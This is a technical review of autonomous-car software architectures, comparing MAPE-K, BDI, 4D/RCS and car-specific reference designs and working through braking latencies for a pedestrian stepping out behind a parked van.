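A managing system that can slow a car or switch off its camera can do so at the wrong time, so its logic needs the same kind of safety evidence as the driving software. Engineers have to show that the car is safe in each configuration and during each switch between configurations. This work grows quickly with the number of settings. For example, a manager with three fusion modes and four speed limits can put the car into 12 configurations, with 132 possible switches between them.

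Kephart and Chess thought it virtually impossible to build test systems as large and complex as the real ones, and suggested running new elements alongside established ones that people already trust. A car maker could do something similar by letting a new manager record the changes it would make without carrying them out. This would reveal false alarms, but not how the car behaves after a change. In *Towards Verification of Self-Healing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Horeis and Rinaldo (2023) treat the verification of self-healing cars as a problem in its own right, and the field is still working towards a solution.

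Several managers can also interfere with each other. Suppose one loop restarts the radar to clear a fault while another makes the car rely on radar because the camera is dirty. Each action is reasonable, but together they leave the car almost blind. In *Modeling and Analyzing MAPE-K Feedback Loops for Self-adaptation*, Arcaini, Riccobene and Scandurra describe each loop in a formal language and check the description for unwanted interactions like this before anyone builds the system.

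Their example is a row of roadside cameras that work together to track traffic jams. One loop regroups the cameras as a jam grows or shrinks, another responds when a neighbouring camera stops working, and a third handles a camera's internal faults. This approach suits a car with a few well-defined loops, but it can only find conflicts that the formal description includes. It wouldn't reveal that two sensors share a fuse unless an engineer had included the fuse in that description.

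Another weakness is how methods choose a change. Mahdavi Hezavehi finds that most select the option with the greatest expected benefit, some also consider its cost, and few consider its risk. This is understandable for a website, where a bad change might slow a few pages, but a car needs to rule out dangerous options before comparing the benefits of the rest. The driver-attention loop is one of the exceptions, since it treats risk as a separate objective. Weyns and colleagues list guaranteeing the goals of a combined MAPE and control system as an open problem.

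### Combining MAPE-K with goal-driven agents

MAPE-K also doesn't specify how to drive. It leaves driving to the managed system when used as a manager, and when used as the driving loop itself, it has a plan stage but doesn't define what a plan should contain. Berntzen and colleagues used three rules for that stage, which is enough to follow a line on a warehouse floor, but in NIST's analysis, overtaking alone required more than two dozen conditions.

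*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 2024 workshop, compares MAPE-K with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, looking to them for some of what MAPE-K lacks. A BDI agent is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, and the plans it has committed to. For example, a car might store the belief that the next exit is closed and the goal of reaching a hospital, and commit to a plan to leave at the following exit.

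MAPE-K and BDI come from different research communities. MAPE-K keeps a system within a safe and stable range as conditions change, while a BDI agent pursues goals and changes plans when one stops working. A MAPE-K loop can log the output of each stage, which helps an engineer trace a fault. A BDI agent can report the belief and goal behind an action, which is closer to the explanation a passenger would want. BDI is weaker at specifying where beliefs come from, whereas MAPE-K has a stage for collecting data.

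Farrell and colleagues suggest four ways to combine them. The driving examples here are illustrations:

| Combination | How it works | Possible use in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Agent inside the loop | The agent performs the analyse and plan stages | It weighs slowing down against leaving the motorway when a camera degrades |
| Loop over the agent | The loop changes the agent's goals, its plans or how it chooses between them | It removes overtaking from the available plans while the radar is faulty |
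| Agent over several loops | The agent switches between loops designed for different modes | It changes from a motorway loop to a city loop at the exit |
| Agent as a safety shell | An independent agent intercepts unsafe actions | It blocks a lane change into an occupied lane |

Putting the loop over the agent is probably the easiest option to justify for a car with working driving software, because the loop limits what the car may attempt without taking over the choice of manoeuvre. The safety shell gives stronger protection, but it has to judge individual actions quickly enough to stop them.

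Farrell and colleagues take their examples of these combinations from pipeline inspection, underwater vehicles, drones, nuclear sites and robots that work with people, not from road traffic. In the pipeline case, developers have demonstrated an agent that uses data on how well the robot's skills are performing to choose how to reconfigure it. Farrell and colleagues leave formal verification of the four combinations to future work, so the table is better read as design ideas than as proven solutions.

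They recommend starting with a planner, a safety shell and a MAPE-K supervisor, then adding a BDI agent to manage the overall goals. They also recommend giving each perception component a "contract" that states its assumptions, operating range and confidence. For the dirty camera, the contract might guarantee a detection range of 120 metres only above a certain image contrast. The monitor stage would then have a definite condition to check, and the analyse stage could identify what the car loses when that condition fails.

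A BDI agent can only select from the plans in its library, so somebody still has to supply the knowledge of driving.

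## Architectures designed for cars, and what the reviews of them found

The general models leave most of the knowledge of driving to the designer. Architectures designed by engineers who work on cars supply more of it by naming the functions a car needs and the data that pass between them. Behere and Törngren (2016) drew on several prototype vehicles for *A Functional Reference Architecture for Autonomous Driving*. Ulbrich and colleagues built on German research into machine vision, and Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) started from an automotive standard in *A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles*. All three architectures list similar functions but draw the boundaries between them in different places, which affects what a team can build, test or buy separately.

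### A driving intelligence on a vehicle platform

Behere and Törngren refined their architecture over five years, while applying it to prototypes in three categories of vehicle with academic and industrial partners. Thapa and Fernandez (2020), in *A Survey of Reference Architectures for Autonomous Cars*, list its components:

| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| Perception | Sensing, sensor fusion, localization, semantic understanding, world model |
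| Decision and control | Trajectory generation, energy management, diagnosis and fault management, reactive control, vehicle platform abstraction |
| Vehicle platform manipulation | Platform stabilization, passive safety, trajectory execution (propulsion, steering and braking) |

The groups follow sense-plan-act. For example, when a delivery van has stopped at the kerb, sensor fusion combines the camera and radar measurements of it into one object. Semantic understanding classifies the object as a van whose door may open, and the world model stores its position and the free space beside it. Trajectory generation plans a path that leaves room for the door, and trajectory execution steers along that path. If the door opens too late for a new plan, reactive control can brake at once.

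The architecture also has two layers, a "cognitive driving intelligence" and the vehicle platform beneath it. Behere and Törngren consider two extremes for the platform, making it as "dumb" as possible or making it an autonomous system with limited intelligence. A dumb platform might only apply the requested brake pressure, while a more intelligent one might accept a whole trajectory and keep itself stable along the way. They recommend a clean split between the driving intelligence and the platform.

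A clean split would let a car maker test the two halves separately, or use one driving intelligence in several models. But Törngren also co-wrote the 2016 Scania study, which warned that a separate driving intelligence might be unsuitable for a safe driverless truck. The two positions are compatible only if the interface carries enough information. A driving intelligence that can request braking but receives no signal when a brake circuit fails will plan stops that the car can't make.

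### Four columns and three levels

Ulbrich and colleagues arrange their functions in a grid. The rows are the three levels of driving: navigation, guidance and stabilization. The columns are perception of the surroundings and of the car itself, planning and control, localization and maps, and communication with people and other vehicles. Data rise through perception and descend through planning, so the main flow looks like an upside-down U.

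| Level | Perception supplies | Planning sends down |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The road network and traffic flow | A route and its alternatives |
| Guidance | A scene | One or more target poses |
| Stabilization | Simple features, with little delay | Commands for steering, brakes and drive |

Ulbrich and colleagues credit Albus with the idea of using a hierarchy for perception as well as control. They take three things from Dickmanns's group in Munich: the main signal flow, the feedback loops at several levels, and a knowledge base that combines current observations with background knowledge.

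Some architectures designed for cars distinguish between a scene and a situation. Regardless of the car's goals, a scene is a snapshot of the road, everything moving on it, the car itself and the relationships between them. A situation is the part of the scene that matters for particular goals, together with any information needed to pursue them. A cyclist coming up on the right is always part of the scene, but matters far more to the situation if the car is about to turn right. Perception can therefore produce one scene, from which the planner, the passenger display and the radio link each select what they need. Some earlier designs assessed the situation inside perception, which made perception depend on the car's goals.

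Guidance sends stabilization target poses, which can specify a position, direction and speed, along with limits such as the drivable area. Suppose the route leaves the motorway at an exit full of slow traffic. Guidance picks a gap in the queue and sends it to stabilization as a target pose. Stabilization calculates candidate trajectories, finds that they all require harsh braking, and reports the problem to guidance. Guidance can then skip the exit and take the next one, because navigation has already supplied alternative routes. In an earlier version of the architecture, navigation supplied only the next navigation point, so guidance couldn't calculate whether missing the exit would add two minutes to the trip or forty.

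This hierarchy is looser than those of NASREM and 4D/RCS. The guidance level may depart from a route that the car could still physically follow because another is better at that moment. Ulbrich and colleagues favour this arrangement but report that it is controversial. The arrangement seems right for a car, since the navigation level has little information about the gap in the next lane.

The architecture also updates the map from a local scene built without map data, to avoid reinforcing old map errors. Suppose road workers have removed a lane, but the map still shows it. If perception used the map to interpret a faint line as a lane marking, updating the map from that result would preserve the error. Likewise, the architecture may use lanes to predict where other vehicles will go, but it has to keep the original tracking results, because the car might otherwise overlook a driver who leaves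 the lane.

Ulbrich and colleagues say that real driving has proved their architecture, which they applied in Stadtpilot and in aFAS, a project for an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders. Neither project had implemented the road-level model of the surroundings, the route alternatives or the choice between several target poses. Stadtpilot also lacked recognition of traffic signs and lights. The projects therefore support only the core of the design. The motorway exit example depends on one of the missing parts.

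The diagram also has no settled place for prediction. Perception predicts where a tracked car will be in the next measurement, guidance predicts how a merge will develop, and stabilization may predict movements over the next moment. Ulbrich and colleagues consider adding a third dimension for prediction. 4D/RCS handles it more neatly because every node has a world model that predicts for its own level.

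### Functions taken from a standard

Serban and colleagues object that most published architectures describe an existing vehicle, so another team can't trace why each component exists. Serban and colleagues instead start from J3016 and look for a component to perform each function in its definition of the dynamic driving task. They add destination planning and fallback, which a level 5 car also needs.

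To arrange the functions, they turn to robotics, which they say automotive software engineers often ignore. They reject pure sense-plan-act because a plan may be out of date before the robot carries it out. They also consider a design with one layer for components that store no state, one for those that use knowledge of the past and one for those that use predictions of the future, but it doesn't specify how the layers share this knowledge. They choose NIST's RCS because each node can either react or deliberate, depending on how much its world model contains.

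A node that keeps a safe distance needs only the gap to the vehicle ahead, the desired gap and the car's speed. It uses these to predict whether the gap will shrink, and brakes if the gap is too small or soon will be. The node that decides whether to overtake needs a much more detailed world model, which has to include, for example, an upcoming right turn that would make overtaking almost pointless. It can take longer to decide, because a delay mostly makes the journey less pleasant.

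The complete architecture passes data through seven groups: sensor abstractions, sensor fusion, the world model, behaviour generation, planning, vehicle control and actuator interfaces. Data management and safety management run alongside them. Data management includes an audit database, similar to an aircraft's black box, for settling questions of liability. Planning can use functions that a carmaker buys from suppliers, such as lane keeping or automated parking, and each of these can be an RCS node.

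Serban and colleagues depart from RCS in how the nodes exchange data. In their account of RCS, higher nodes use information that lower nodes have extracted. In a car, several levels may need the same measurement, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, so they use "tee-and-join" pipelines. These split sensor data into a short path for quick reactions and a longer one for deliberate manoeuvres, then join the paths before the actuators. Strict layers would have limited which components could work together, while allowing every component to exchange data with every other would have lost the hierarchy.

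The join needs a rule for conflicting commands. If the short path sends a command for emergency braking while the long path sends one to accelerate and complete a lane change, the actuators can't carry out both. Serban and colleagues attach a priority to each message but leave the car maker to set the priorities. That is understandable in a general design, but it leaves open one of the most important decisions for safety.

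They also criticize Behere and Törngren for making one block responsible for too much. They ask whether the same component would decide to turn left at the junction, decide to overtake the car in front and generate the trajectories for both. They say trajectory generation is the only separate component in the decision group, which is a slight overstatement because Thapa and Fernandez list four others. But none of those four chooses a manoeuvre, so the question still applies. Their own architecture doesn't fully separate responsibilities either, because its behaviour generation group contains both destination routing and tactical choices.

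The larger weakness is that Serban and colleagues didn't build a vehicle to test this design. They judge it by whether it covers the functions in J3016, which they acknowledge is a broad description of automation with no strict requirements for achieving it. Coverage therefore shows that each named function has a component, but a car could have all of these components and still be unsafe. They also concede that nobody can prove their division into components is the correct one.

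### What is new in them

| Architecture | Taken from general models | Added for cars | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behere and Törngren | The order of sense-plan-act, and a world model | The split between driving intelligence and platform | Several prototypes |
| Ulbrich and colleagues | Albus's hierarchy and Dickmanns's vision loops | Scenes, situations, maps and target poses | Two research projects, in part |
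| Serban and colleagues | The RCS node | Functions from J3016, and a place for suppliers' products | No vehicle |

The sense-plan-act hierarchies influenced these designs far more than OODA or MAPE-K did. Serban and colleagues cite IBM's blueprint for autonomic computing among their robotics literature but don't use its MAPE-K loop. Ulbrich and colleagues include some of a MAPE-K manager's work but spread it through the driving functions instead of giving it to one managing system. For example, their self-perception covers worn components and the energy supply, and their execution monitoring can deactivate the system or its modules.

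Behere and Törngren make a stronger claim to novelty. After comparing their architecture with similar ones, they say explicit components for world modelling, semantic understanding and vehicle platform abstraction "seem unique" to it. In his doctoral thesis, *Reference Architectures for Highly Automated Driving* (2016), Behere limits this claim to automated driving and adds that such components are "not unusual" in artificial intelligence and robotics.

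That qualification is necessary because 4D/RCS, which NIST also designed for driving, had a world model in every node. Its sensory processing grouped pixels into objects, and its knowledge database stored types of object. Together, these functions provide much of semantic understanding.

Even the narrower claim is doubtful for world modelling. Dickmanns's group used a dynamic knowledge base in road vehicles long before 2016, and Ulbrich and colleagues treat it as a forerunner of their own scene model. *Functional System Architectures towards Fully Automated Driving* (Taş, Kuhnt and colleagues, 2016) examines an automated car from Ulm University that combined its sensor results into an explicit environment model. Some car designs did lack such a model; according to Serban and colleagues, the behaviour planner in the Korean competition car A1 combined the sensor data itself. So Behere and Törngren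 were right that car engineers often neglected the world model, but theirs wasn't the only car architecture to have one.

Vehicle platform abstraction has the best claim to be new. The lower levels of 4D/RCS also hide the details of the actuators, but they belong to the same hierarchy as the planners. Behere and Törngren treat the platform as a separate layer, which suits an industry where one company may supply the car and another the driving software. Their contribution here is more about how to divide the work than how a car drives.

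Behere's thesis, which also serves as a review, presents two reference architectures, one for a single automated vehicle and one for vehicles that coordinate by radio, and compares their components with those of similar designs. Mohan recommends it as a review of car architectures, but the recommendation is not independent, because Törngren supervised Mohan's thesis and Behere co-supervised it.

### Who controls the tyres

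Mohan also recommends *Integrated control methodologies for road vehicles* (Gordon, Howell and Brandao, 2003) for the same purpose, but its subject is narrower than that suggests. It reviews how a car's interacting control systems should work together and illustrates its approach with an example from handling. The driving architectures mostly treat these systems as actuators at the bottom of the diagram, but the systems have a hierarchy of their own.

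Gordon and colleagues compare central and decentralized control. A single central controller would take too much time and money to design and validate. Fully separate controllers can affect each other in ways nobody modelled, and at worst make the car unstable. They propose several layers with explicit coordination, so that engineers can keep their modules while preventing conflicts between them.

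Suppose a car isn't turning sharply enough and needs an extra turning moment of 2,000 newton-metres. The brakes can supply it by slowing the wheels on one side, and so can a rear axle that steers. If separate controllers for the brakes and the rear axle each respond to the error by supplying the full amount, the car gets 4,000 newton-metres and turns too sharply.

Skrickij, Kojis and colleagues (2024), in *Review of Integrated Chassis Control Techniques for Automated Ground Vehicles*, return to the same choice two decades later:

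| Structure | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Makers can buy each system from a supplier and tune it easily | The systems may interfere with each other |
| Centralized | One controller prevents conflicts | Suppliers have to share their algorithms, new actuators are hard to add, and one failure disables everything |
| Coordinated | A shared controller divides the work, and separate controllers run the actuators | The review names no specific drawback |

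They prefer the coordinated structure. Its top level calculates the total force or moment the car needs, the middle level divides this between the actuators within their limits, and the bottom level operates each actuator. In the example, if rear steering could supply at most 1,500 newton-metres, the middle level would assign the other 500 to the brakes. It could also shift the work if one actuator failed, so Skrickij and colleagues consider this kind of control a source of redundancy for automated cars.

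These reviews expose a problem in the driving architectures. Serban and colleagues criticize Behere and Törngren for grouping steering, acceleration and braking in one component, and give steering and speed separate controllers. But both controllers depend on the same tyres. As a rough approximation, the tyres limit the car's total acceleration:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2} \le a_{\max}$$

Here $a_x$ is acceleration or braking along the road and $a_y$ is acceleration across it. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total and the car is cornering at 5 m/s², only about 6.2 m/s² remains for braking. A speed controller set to use all 8 will command more braking than the tyres can deliver. Serban and colleagues put a trajectory controller above the other two, but they describe tyre limits as something each can handle independently. Separate components may make development easier, but they need a coordinator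 that divides the available grip between them.

The boundary between driving software and chassis also remains unsettled. Skrickij and colleagues find that path-following research usually treats the steering angle as the output, while chassis-control research works with forces and moments. The two fields have mostly worked separately, so a designer who connects a planner from one to a controller from the other has to convert between steering angles and forces or moments.

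The choice of a coordinated structure rests partly on industrial convenience, which is a good reason but not evidence of safety. Some of the results in the review also cover only a limited range of driving conditions. In one simulation, a controller that combined four-wheel steering, damping and separate wheel torques followed its planned path accurately at lateral accelerations of up to 2.6 m/s², which are typical of gentle cornering and well below those of an emergency swerve.

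### Which cars coped with faults

Taş and colleagues compare complete vehicles by how well each one's architecture handles inaccurate measurements, component failures and unexpected traffic. They define robustness as the ability to operate properly in a wide range of conditions, and do not compare the quality of individual algorithms.

| Vehicle | Helpful feature | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Boss, winner of the US DARPA Urban Challenge | It detected when it was stuck and tried increasingly different manoeuvres | A later version couldn't resolve conflicting perception data |
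| Bertha, from Karlsruhe and Daimler | It located itself precisely with inexpensive sensors | No fallback for missed objects or degraded operation |
| BRAiVE and Deeva, from Italy | None named | Uncertainty grew from one separate layer to the next, which could make the car too cautious, and no module handled failures |
| A1, winner of a Korean competition | A manager detected failed modules and replaced them with backups | Only the most basic fault handling |
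| Shelley, a race car | A separate monitor could bring it to a controlled stop | The stop assumed a track without obstacles |
| Ulm University's car | It combined overlapping sensors and tracked their uncertainty | No system monitor, and heavy dependence on an accurate map |
| Jack, from Audi | It compared map data with perception and entered a safe state if they disagreed | None named |

From these vehicles they derive a list of desirable features. A car should have overlapping sensors of different types, carry uncertainty from perception into planning, and send feedback from the controllers to the motion planner. It should also have a monitor for the whole system and be able to continue with reduced functions. The upward reports from stabilization to guidance in Ulbrich and colleagues' architecture meet the need for feedback well, because they give the behaviour planner information it lacked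 in Boss's successor.

Taş and colleagues conclude that the vehicles able to deal with faults performed well. This is plausible, and in A1 the system manager prevented some accidents caused by software errors. But Bertha completed its well-known route without a fallback, and the cars had very different tasks. The review includes no common test or failure rate, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of better sensors, easier roads or a more experienced team. Designers can best use its list as a set of questions.

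Taş and colleagues argue most firmly for distributed architectures, in which separate computing units run separate modules, because a single, centralized unit makes it hard to detect a failure and switch to a backup. The A1 team tried a centralized design first and abandoned it. In 2016 Taş and colleagues didn't expect centralized designs to return.

Car makers have since moved their hardware in the opposite direction, from many small control units to a central computing platform, as Ang, Dupuis and colleagues (2024) describe in *Autonomous Driving Architecture (ADA)*, a white paper from the IEEE Standards Association. This doesn't fully contradict the earlier review, because Taş and colleagues also count separate processes on one computer as distributed. Software on a central computer can still be modular, and a crashed module can be easy to restart, but a failure of the computer itself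 would affect every module, so the backup is needed for the whole computer rather than for each module.

### Too vague for a threat analysis

Thapa and Fernandez want to find the places where an attacker could interfere with a car and attach a defence to each. They compare eight architectures by the standards each one uses, its main components, the viewpoints it shows, whether it extends beyond the vehicle, any analysis of safety, security or privacy, and its use cases. A use case describes how somebody uses the system, such as a mechanic reading fault codes through the diagnostic port.

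They find all eight architectures too imprecise. All of them rely on block diagrams, and only one includes use cases, which it describes briefly. Four have no safety, security or privacy analysis, including Behere and Törngren's, even though it uses concepts from the safety standard ISO 26262.

This objection is fair for their purpose, because a box marked "sensors" doesn't show whether an attacker could reach the camera through a wireless link, a USB port or the diagnostic port. The one architecture with use cases does separate these interfaces, because its designers wanted to control who could read a driver's data. A threat analyst can start from that list of interfaces, whereas the functional diagrams mainly show what happens to data already inside the system.

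The survey is less thorough than its eight entries suggest. Two of them describe the same car, A1, in different publications. The survey leaves out Ulbrich and colleagues' work, and cites an earlier version of Serban and colleagues' work without including it in the comparison. Three of the eight entries come with some security analysis, and developers designed one specifically to analyse where attackers could strike. Thapa and Fernandez offer guidelines for a better architecture but leave building it to later work, so their survey doesn't show how much detail would be enough.

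More detail would also make a reference architecture useful for fewer cars, because it applies to many only by leaving out the wiring and code, where many vulnerabilities lie. A practical compromise might be to keep the general diagram and require each carmaker to add every external connection to it before starting a threat analysis.

Architects disagree about how to handle radio messages from other vehicles. Taş and colleagues treat them as an array of redundant sensors. Ulbrich and colleagues handle them separately because a message can be deliberately misleading and can contain anything from a raw feature to a planned manoeuvre. Separate treatment is safer because an attacker can time a false warning to do the most harm, whereas errors from a dirty camera are accidental.

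### The rest of the vehicle

Mohan also finds that published designs for automated driving, including those from research projects and competitions, concentrate on the driving application and neglect the rest of the vehicle. They seldom cover the systems that keep sensors clean or passengers comfortable, although these can affect the driving system. They also contain little about fitting automation into an existing vehicle platform, which is arguably the more common task for a car maker.

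One of his examples shows how a small omission can affect many parts of a design. A safety argument relies on a side camera and a radar watching the same area, but tests reveal that, in some markets, spray from the road makes the camera useless 40% of the time. The car then has only one working sensor for that area, so the argument fails. Moving the camera might disrupt the software that classifies objects, and the longer cable could introduce errors. Adding a wiper would require more power, new control logic and another control unit that has to meet safety requirements.

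The problem can also start in a control unit outside the driving system. If that unit begins to use too much power, it could deprive the driving computer of electricity. Mohan asks whether the unit should be redesigned so that the car can restart it when this happens. A functional diagram won't show the risk, because the two units exchange no data.

The car architectures address some of this criticism. Ulbrich and colleagues include wipers, lights, door locks and the horn among the actuators, and their self-perception can estimate wear and remaining energy. Behere and Törngren include components for energy management and for the vehicle platform. Serban and colleagues explain how their components would fit AUTOSAR, a widely used standard for car software. But none gives a method for finding a shared power supply or a camera in the path of the spray. In Mohan's own method, engineers extract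 such information from the existing vehicle's diagnostic specifications and record their assumptions while the information is still uncertain.

### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Comparing these designs is harder because the same words mean different things in different designs. In 4D/RCS, behaviour generation covers both planning and execution. Serban and colleagues use the term for the group that sits above planning and chooses what the car should do. Ulbrich and colleagues used "world modelling" for part of the map system in an earlier version of their architecture, but dropped the term because other engineers would have misunderstood it. "Layer" can mean either a control level or one side of the split between driving intelligence and platform.

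SAE International has addressed this problem with J3131, a companion to J3016 that covers terms for a reference architecture for automated driving systems. J3131's current status is unclear. In early 2020, Serban and colleagues still described J3016 as the only standard recommended practice for building autonomous vehicles, but J3016 doesn't prescribe an architecture.

Ang and colleagues propose a fuller framework, but its layers are those of a software platform:

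| Layer | Contents |
|---|---|
| Application interface | Tools for building, testing and distributing applications |
| Service | Driving functions, artificial intelligence, data, security and links to the cloud |
| Infrastructure | The operating system, communication between programs, and real-time and safety frameworks |
| Hardware | Computers, sensors, actuators and the vehicle's physical parts |

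Nearly everything in the other car architectures would fit inside the service layer. The framework therefore complements them by describing what the driving functions run on. It also covers matters they omit, such as the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), ISO 26262's scale from A to D for how rigorously engineers must develop a part. The operating system kernel on the control units must meet ASIL D, the strictest grade, while the kernel on the units that run artificial intelligence needs at most ASIL B.

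The white paper, dated 6 September 2024, carries a notice that it is neither a consensus document nor an IEEE standard, so no car maker has to follow it. It also lets makers build the driving functions as either a modular pipeline or an end-to-end model, as long as the design turns sensor data into a trajectory or control signals. Two cars could therefore both follow the framework without sharing any internal driving interfaces.

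## One loop or many: the four compared on one driving problem

Architectures designed for cars borrow mostly from layered designs such as 4D/RCS, but that doesn't prove a car needs several control loops. Applying all four general models to one driving problem is a better test. The models must first be matched up carefully, because they don't all control the same thing.

### What each one controls

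| | MAPE-K | OODA | NASREM | 4D/RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Usually software | Whatever the decision-maker acts on | A robot | A vehicle or group of vehicles |
| Sense | Monitor | Observe, part of orient | Sensory processing, world modelling | Sensory processing, world modelling |
| Plan | Analyse, plan | Part of orient, decide | Planners in task decomposition | Planners in behaviour generation, value judgment |
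| Act | Execute | Act | Executors | Executors |
| Levels | One, though managers can manage other managers | One, though loops can nest | Six | Five in Demo III |
| Timing | None given | None given | Example replanning intervals from 2 ms to 6 min | Example replanning intervals from 5 ms to 1 min |
| World model | Shared knowledge, mainly about the managed software | Part of orientation | Global memory | A knowledge database in every node |
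| Fault handling | Its main purpose | No separate part | Prepared recovery routines, plus a recommended safety system | Emergency actions in each executor, then help from the level above |

The sense, plan and act rows make the four architectures look more alike than they are. When MAPE-K manages the driving software, its execute stage changes a setting, and another loop has to control the brakes. Weyns and colleagues say that ordinary controllers suit "atomic" actions, such as setting one input, while MAPE suits changes that take several steps and some time. Emergency braking is an atomic action, so it suits an ordinary controller.

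OODA describes how someone makes decisions. An engineer could describe a 4D/RCS node in OODA's terms without changing the node. 4D/RCS doesn't follow the sense-plan-act order very strictly because it combines deliberative and reactive control.

A designer can therefore combine these architectures, for example by putting a MAPE-K manager above the control levels of 4D/RCS. The main choice is whether to drive the car with one loop or with several that run at different speeds.

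### A pedestrian behind a van

Suppose a car is passing a parked van at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so braking alone takes 16.1 metres. That leaves 8.9 metres, which the car covers in 0.64 seconds. In general, the longest delay the car can afford before it brakes is

$$L_{\max} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

where $D$ is the distance to the pedestrian, $v$ is the speed and $a$ is the deceleration.

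Part of the delay is waiting. If a loop runs at a fixed interval and the pedestrian appears just after a cycle has begun, the loop can't respond until the next cycle. The intervals below are those at which the primitive, subsystem and vehicle levels of 4D/RCS replan:

| Interval | Distance covered while waiting | Total distance to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.7 m | 16.8 m | Stops 8.2 m before the pedestrian |
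| 500 ms | 6.9 m | 23.0 m | Stops 2.0 m before the pedestrian |
| 5 s | 69.4 m | 85.5 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h after 1.8 s |

These figures leave out the time needed to process an image and build up brake pressure, so the real margins are smaller.

### Which level has to react

In 4D/RCS, the primitive level replans every 50 ms, but its map reaches only 5 metres. That is less than a third of the braking distance, so a car that waited for the pedestrian to appear on that map would hit them.

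The subsystem level has to react instead, because its map reaches 50 metres. According to Albus and colleagues, a reaction can interrupt the planning cycle, select an emergency plan immediately and start a new cycle. They give the delay through this level's reactive loop as 200 ms in one place and 100 ms in another. Passing the command through the primitive and servo levels can add another 55 ms if it just misses a cycle at each. With the slower figure, the car travels 3.5 metres before it brakes and stops after 19.6 metres.

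NASREM gives about the same result. Its E-move level, the lowest that makes much use of images, replans every 200 ms in the example timings, and the two levels below can add 32 ms. The car would stop after 19.3 metres, but the stop takes 2.3 seconds, slightly longer than the E-move level's planning horizon.

OODA gives no figure for the delay. In the simple circle, braking has to wait for a decision, whereas Boyd's implicit guidance lets orientation trigger braking directly. Since the loop describes a person, human reaction times are a reasonable substitute. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a comparison of racing drivers with automated racing cars, cites typical times of 600 to 700 ms for drivers. With a delay of 650 ms, the car needs 25.1 metres to stop, which is slightly too far.

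A MAPE-K manager shouldn't respond to the pedestrian, but it can help beforehand. Suppose the driving software normally responds in 100 ms, which gives a stopping distance of 17.5 metres, and an overheating computer raises the response time to 500 ms. To keep the same stopping distance, the manager would have to lower the maximum speed to 42 km/h. If MAPE-K is the driving loop itself, as in the robot that Berntzen and colleagues built, the car travels only 0.7 metres during one 50 ms cycle. But that robot follows a painted line, so it has far less to compute in each cycle than a car on a city street.

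### What the slower levels add

A planner that takes seconds is too slow to help once the pedestrian has stepped out, but it can slow the car beforehand. If it treats the van as a place where somebody might be hidden and slows the car from 50 to 40 km/h, the car can stop in 15.8 metres instead of 23.0, with a 500 ms delay in both cases. That saves slightly more distance than removing the delay at 50 km/h would. Slowing down gently, at 2 m/s², takes 1.4 seconds and 17 metres, so the planner has to plan at least that far ahead.

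*Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which another vehicle merges into the car's lane. When the car only reacted, it began braking 0.97 seconds before the collision. When it used a model that predicted the lane change, it gained another 2.5 seconds and avoided the collision. This is one selected scenario, and a prediction model has much less evidence about a pedestrian hidden by a van than about a car drifting towards a lane marking.

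### When the slowest stage sets the pace

A single loop normally has to finish all its work before it acts. Suppose perception takes 80 ms, planning takes 400 ms and sending the brake command takes 20 ms. If the pedestrian appears just after the sensors take a reading, 500 ms pass before the next reading and another 500 ms before the car brakes. With this one-second delay, the car needs 30.0 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

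Overlapping the stages, so that perception starts on a new reading while planning works on the last one, only cuts the longest delay from 1 second to 0.9 seconds. The planner still accepts new data only every 400 ms, and each reading still takes 500 ms to pass through all three stages.

A path from perception straight to the brakes does much better. It takes 100 ms, and perception can accept a reading every 80 ms, so the delay is at most 180 ms and the car stops within 18.6 metres. Such a path is a second loop, even if it shares its sensors and perception software with the first. The low-latency shortcut of Ulbrich and colleagues and the tee-and-join pipelines of Serban and colleagues both work this way.

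### What messages between modules cost

Splitting the work between modules adds delays. If a module runs on a timer, new data wait until the timer next fires. *A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) counts this "idle latency" as a separate part of the total delay in Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes an Autoware configuration with a 100 ms timer for perception and a 30 ms timer for control. Data that just miss both timers wait 130 ms, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.8 metres.

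Moving data also takes time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports an average delay of 522 ms from perception to decision for Autoware on a full-size automated vehicle. Communication between modules took 369 ms of that. In the planning stage, it took 112 of 119 ms. The messaging software converts each camera image or laser scan into a standard format, copies it, and converts it back on arrival.

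He and Shi wrote a replacement that keeps sensor data in shared memory, in the form the algorithms already use. It overwrites old data instead of queuing them, so a module that falls behind skips to the newest reading. When they used it for localization alone, that module's output rose from 7.5 to 9.5 updates a second. They estimate that using it throughout would cut the average delay to 290 ms, so a car at 50 km/h would travel 3.2 metres less during the delay. They projected most of that reduction from the measured delay of each link.

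This is weak evidence against layered control, because a single sense-plan-act loop built from separate modules has the same drawbacks. It better supports having as few modules as possible between the sensors and the brakes.

### How fast driving software is

Published delays differ by a factor of more than 20. At the fast end, *REACT* (2025) describes a lightweight collision-avoidance system that responds in 35 to 50 ms on average on embedded hardware. The student racing software in *(hu)Man vs. Machine* takes 277 ms from end to end.

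*SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a learned driving system. One waits for a large world model, trained to predict video, before every decision. The other runs the world model in the background on a second processor while a smaller model plans the car's path.

| System | What the figure covers | Delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| *REACT* | Average response of the collision-avoidance system | 35–50 ms | 0.5–0.7 m |
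| *SWIFT*, world model in the background | Camera images to planned path | 102–198 ms | 1.4–2.8 m |
| Student racing car | End to end | 277 ms | 3.8 m |
| Autoware, average | Perception to decision | 522 ms | 7.2 m |
| Typical human driver | Reaction time | 600–700 ms | 8.3–9.7 m |
| *SWIFT*, waiting for the world model | Camera images to planned path | 928 ms | 12.9 m |
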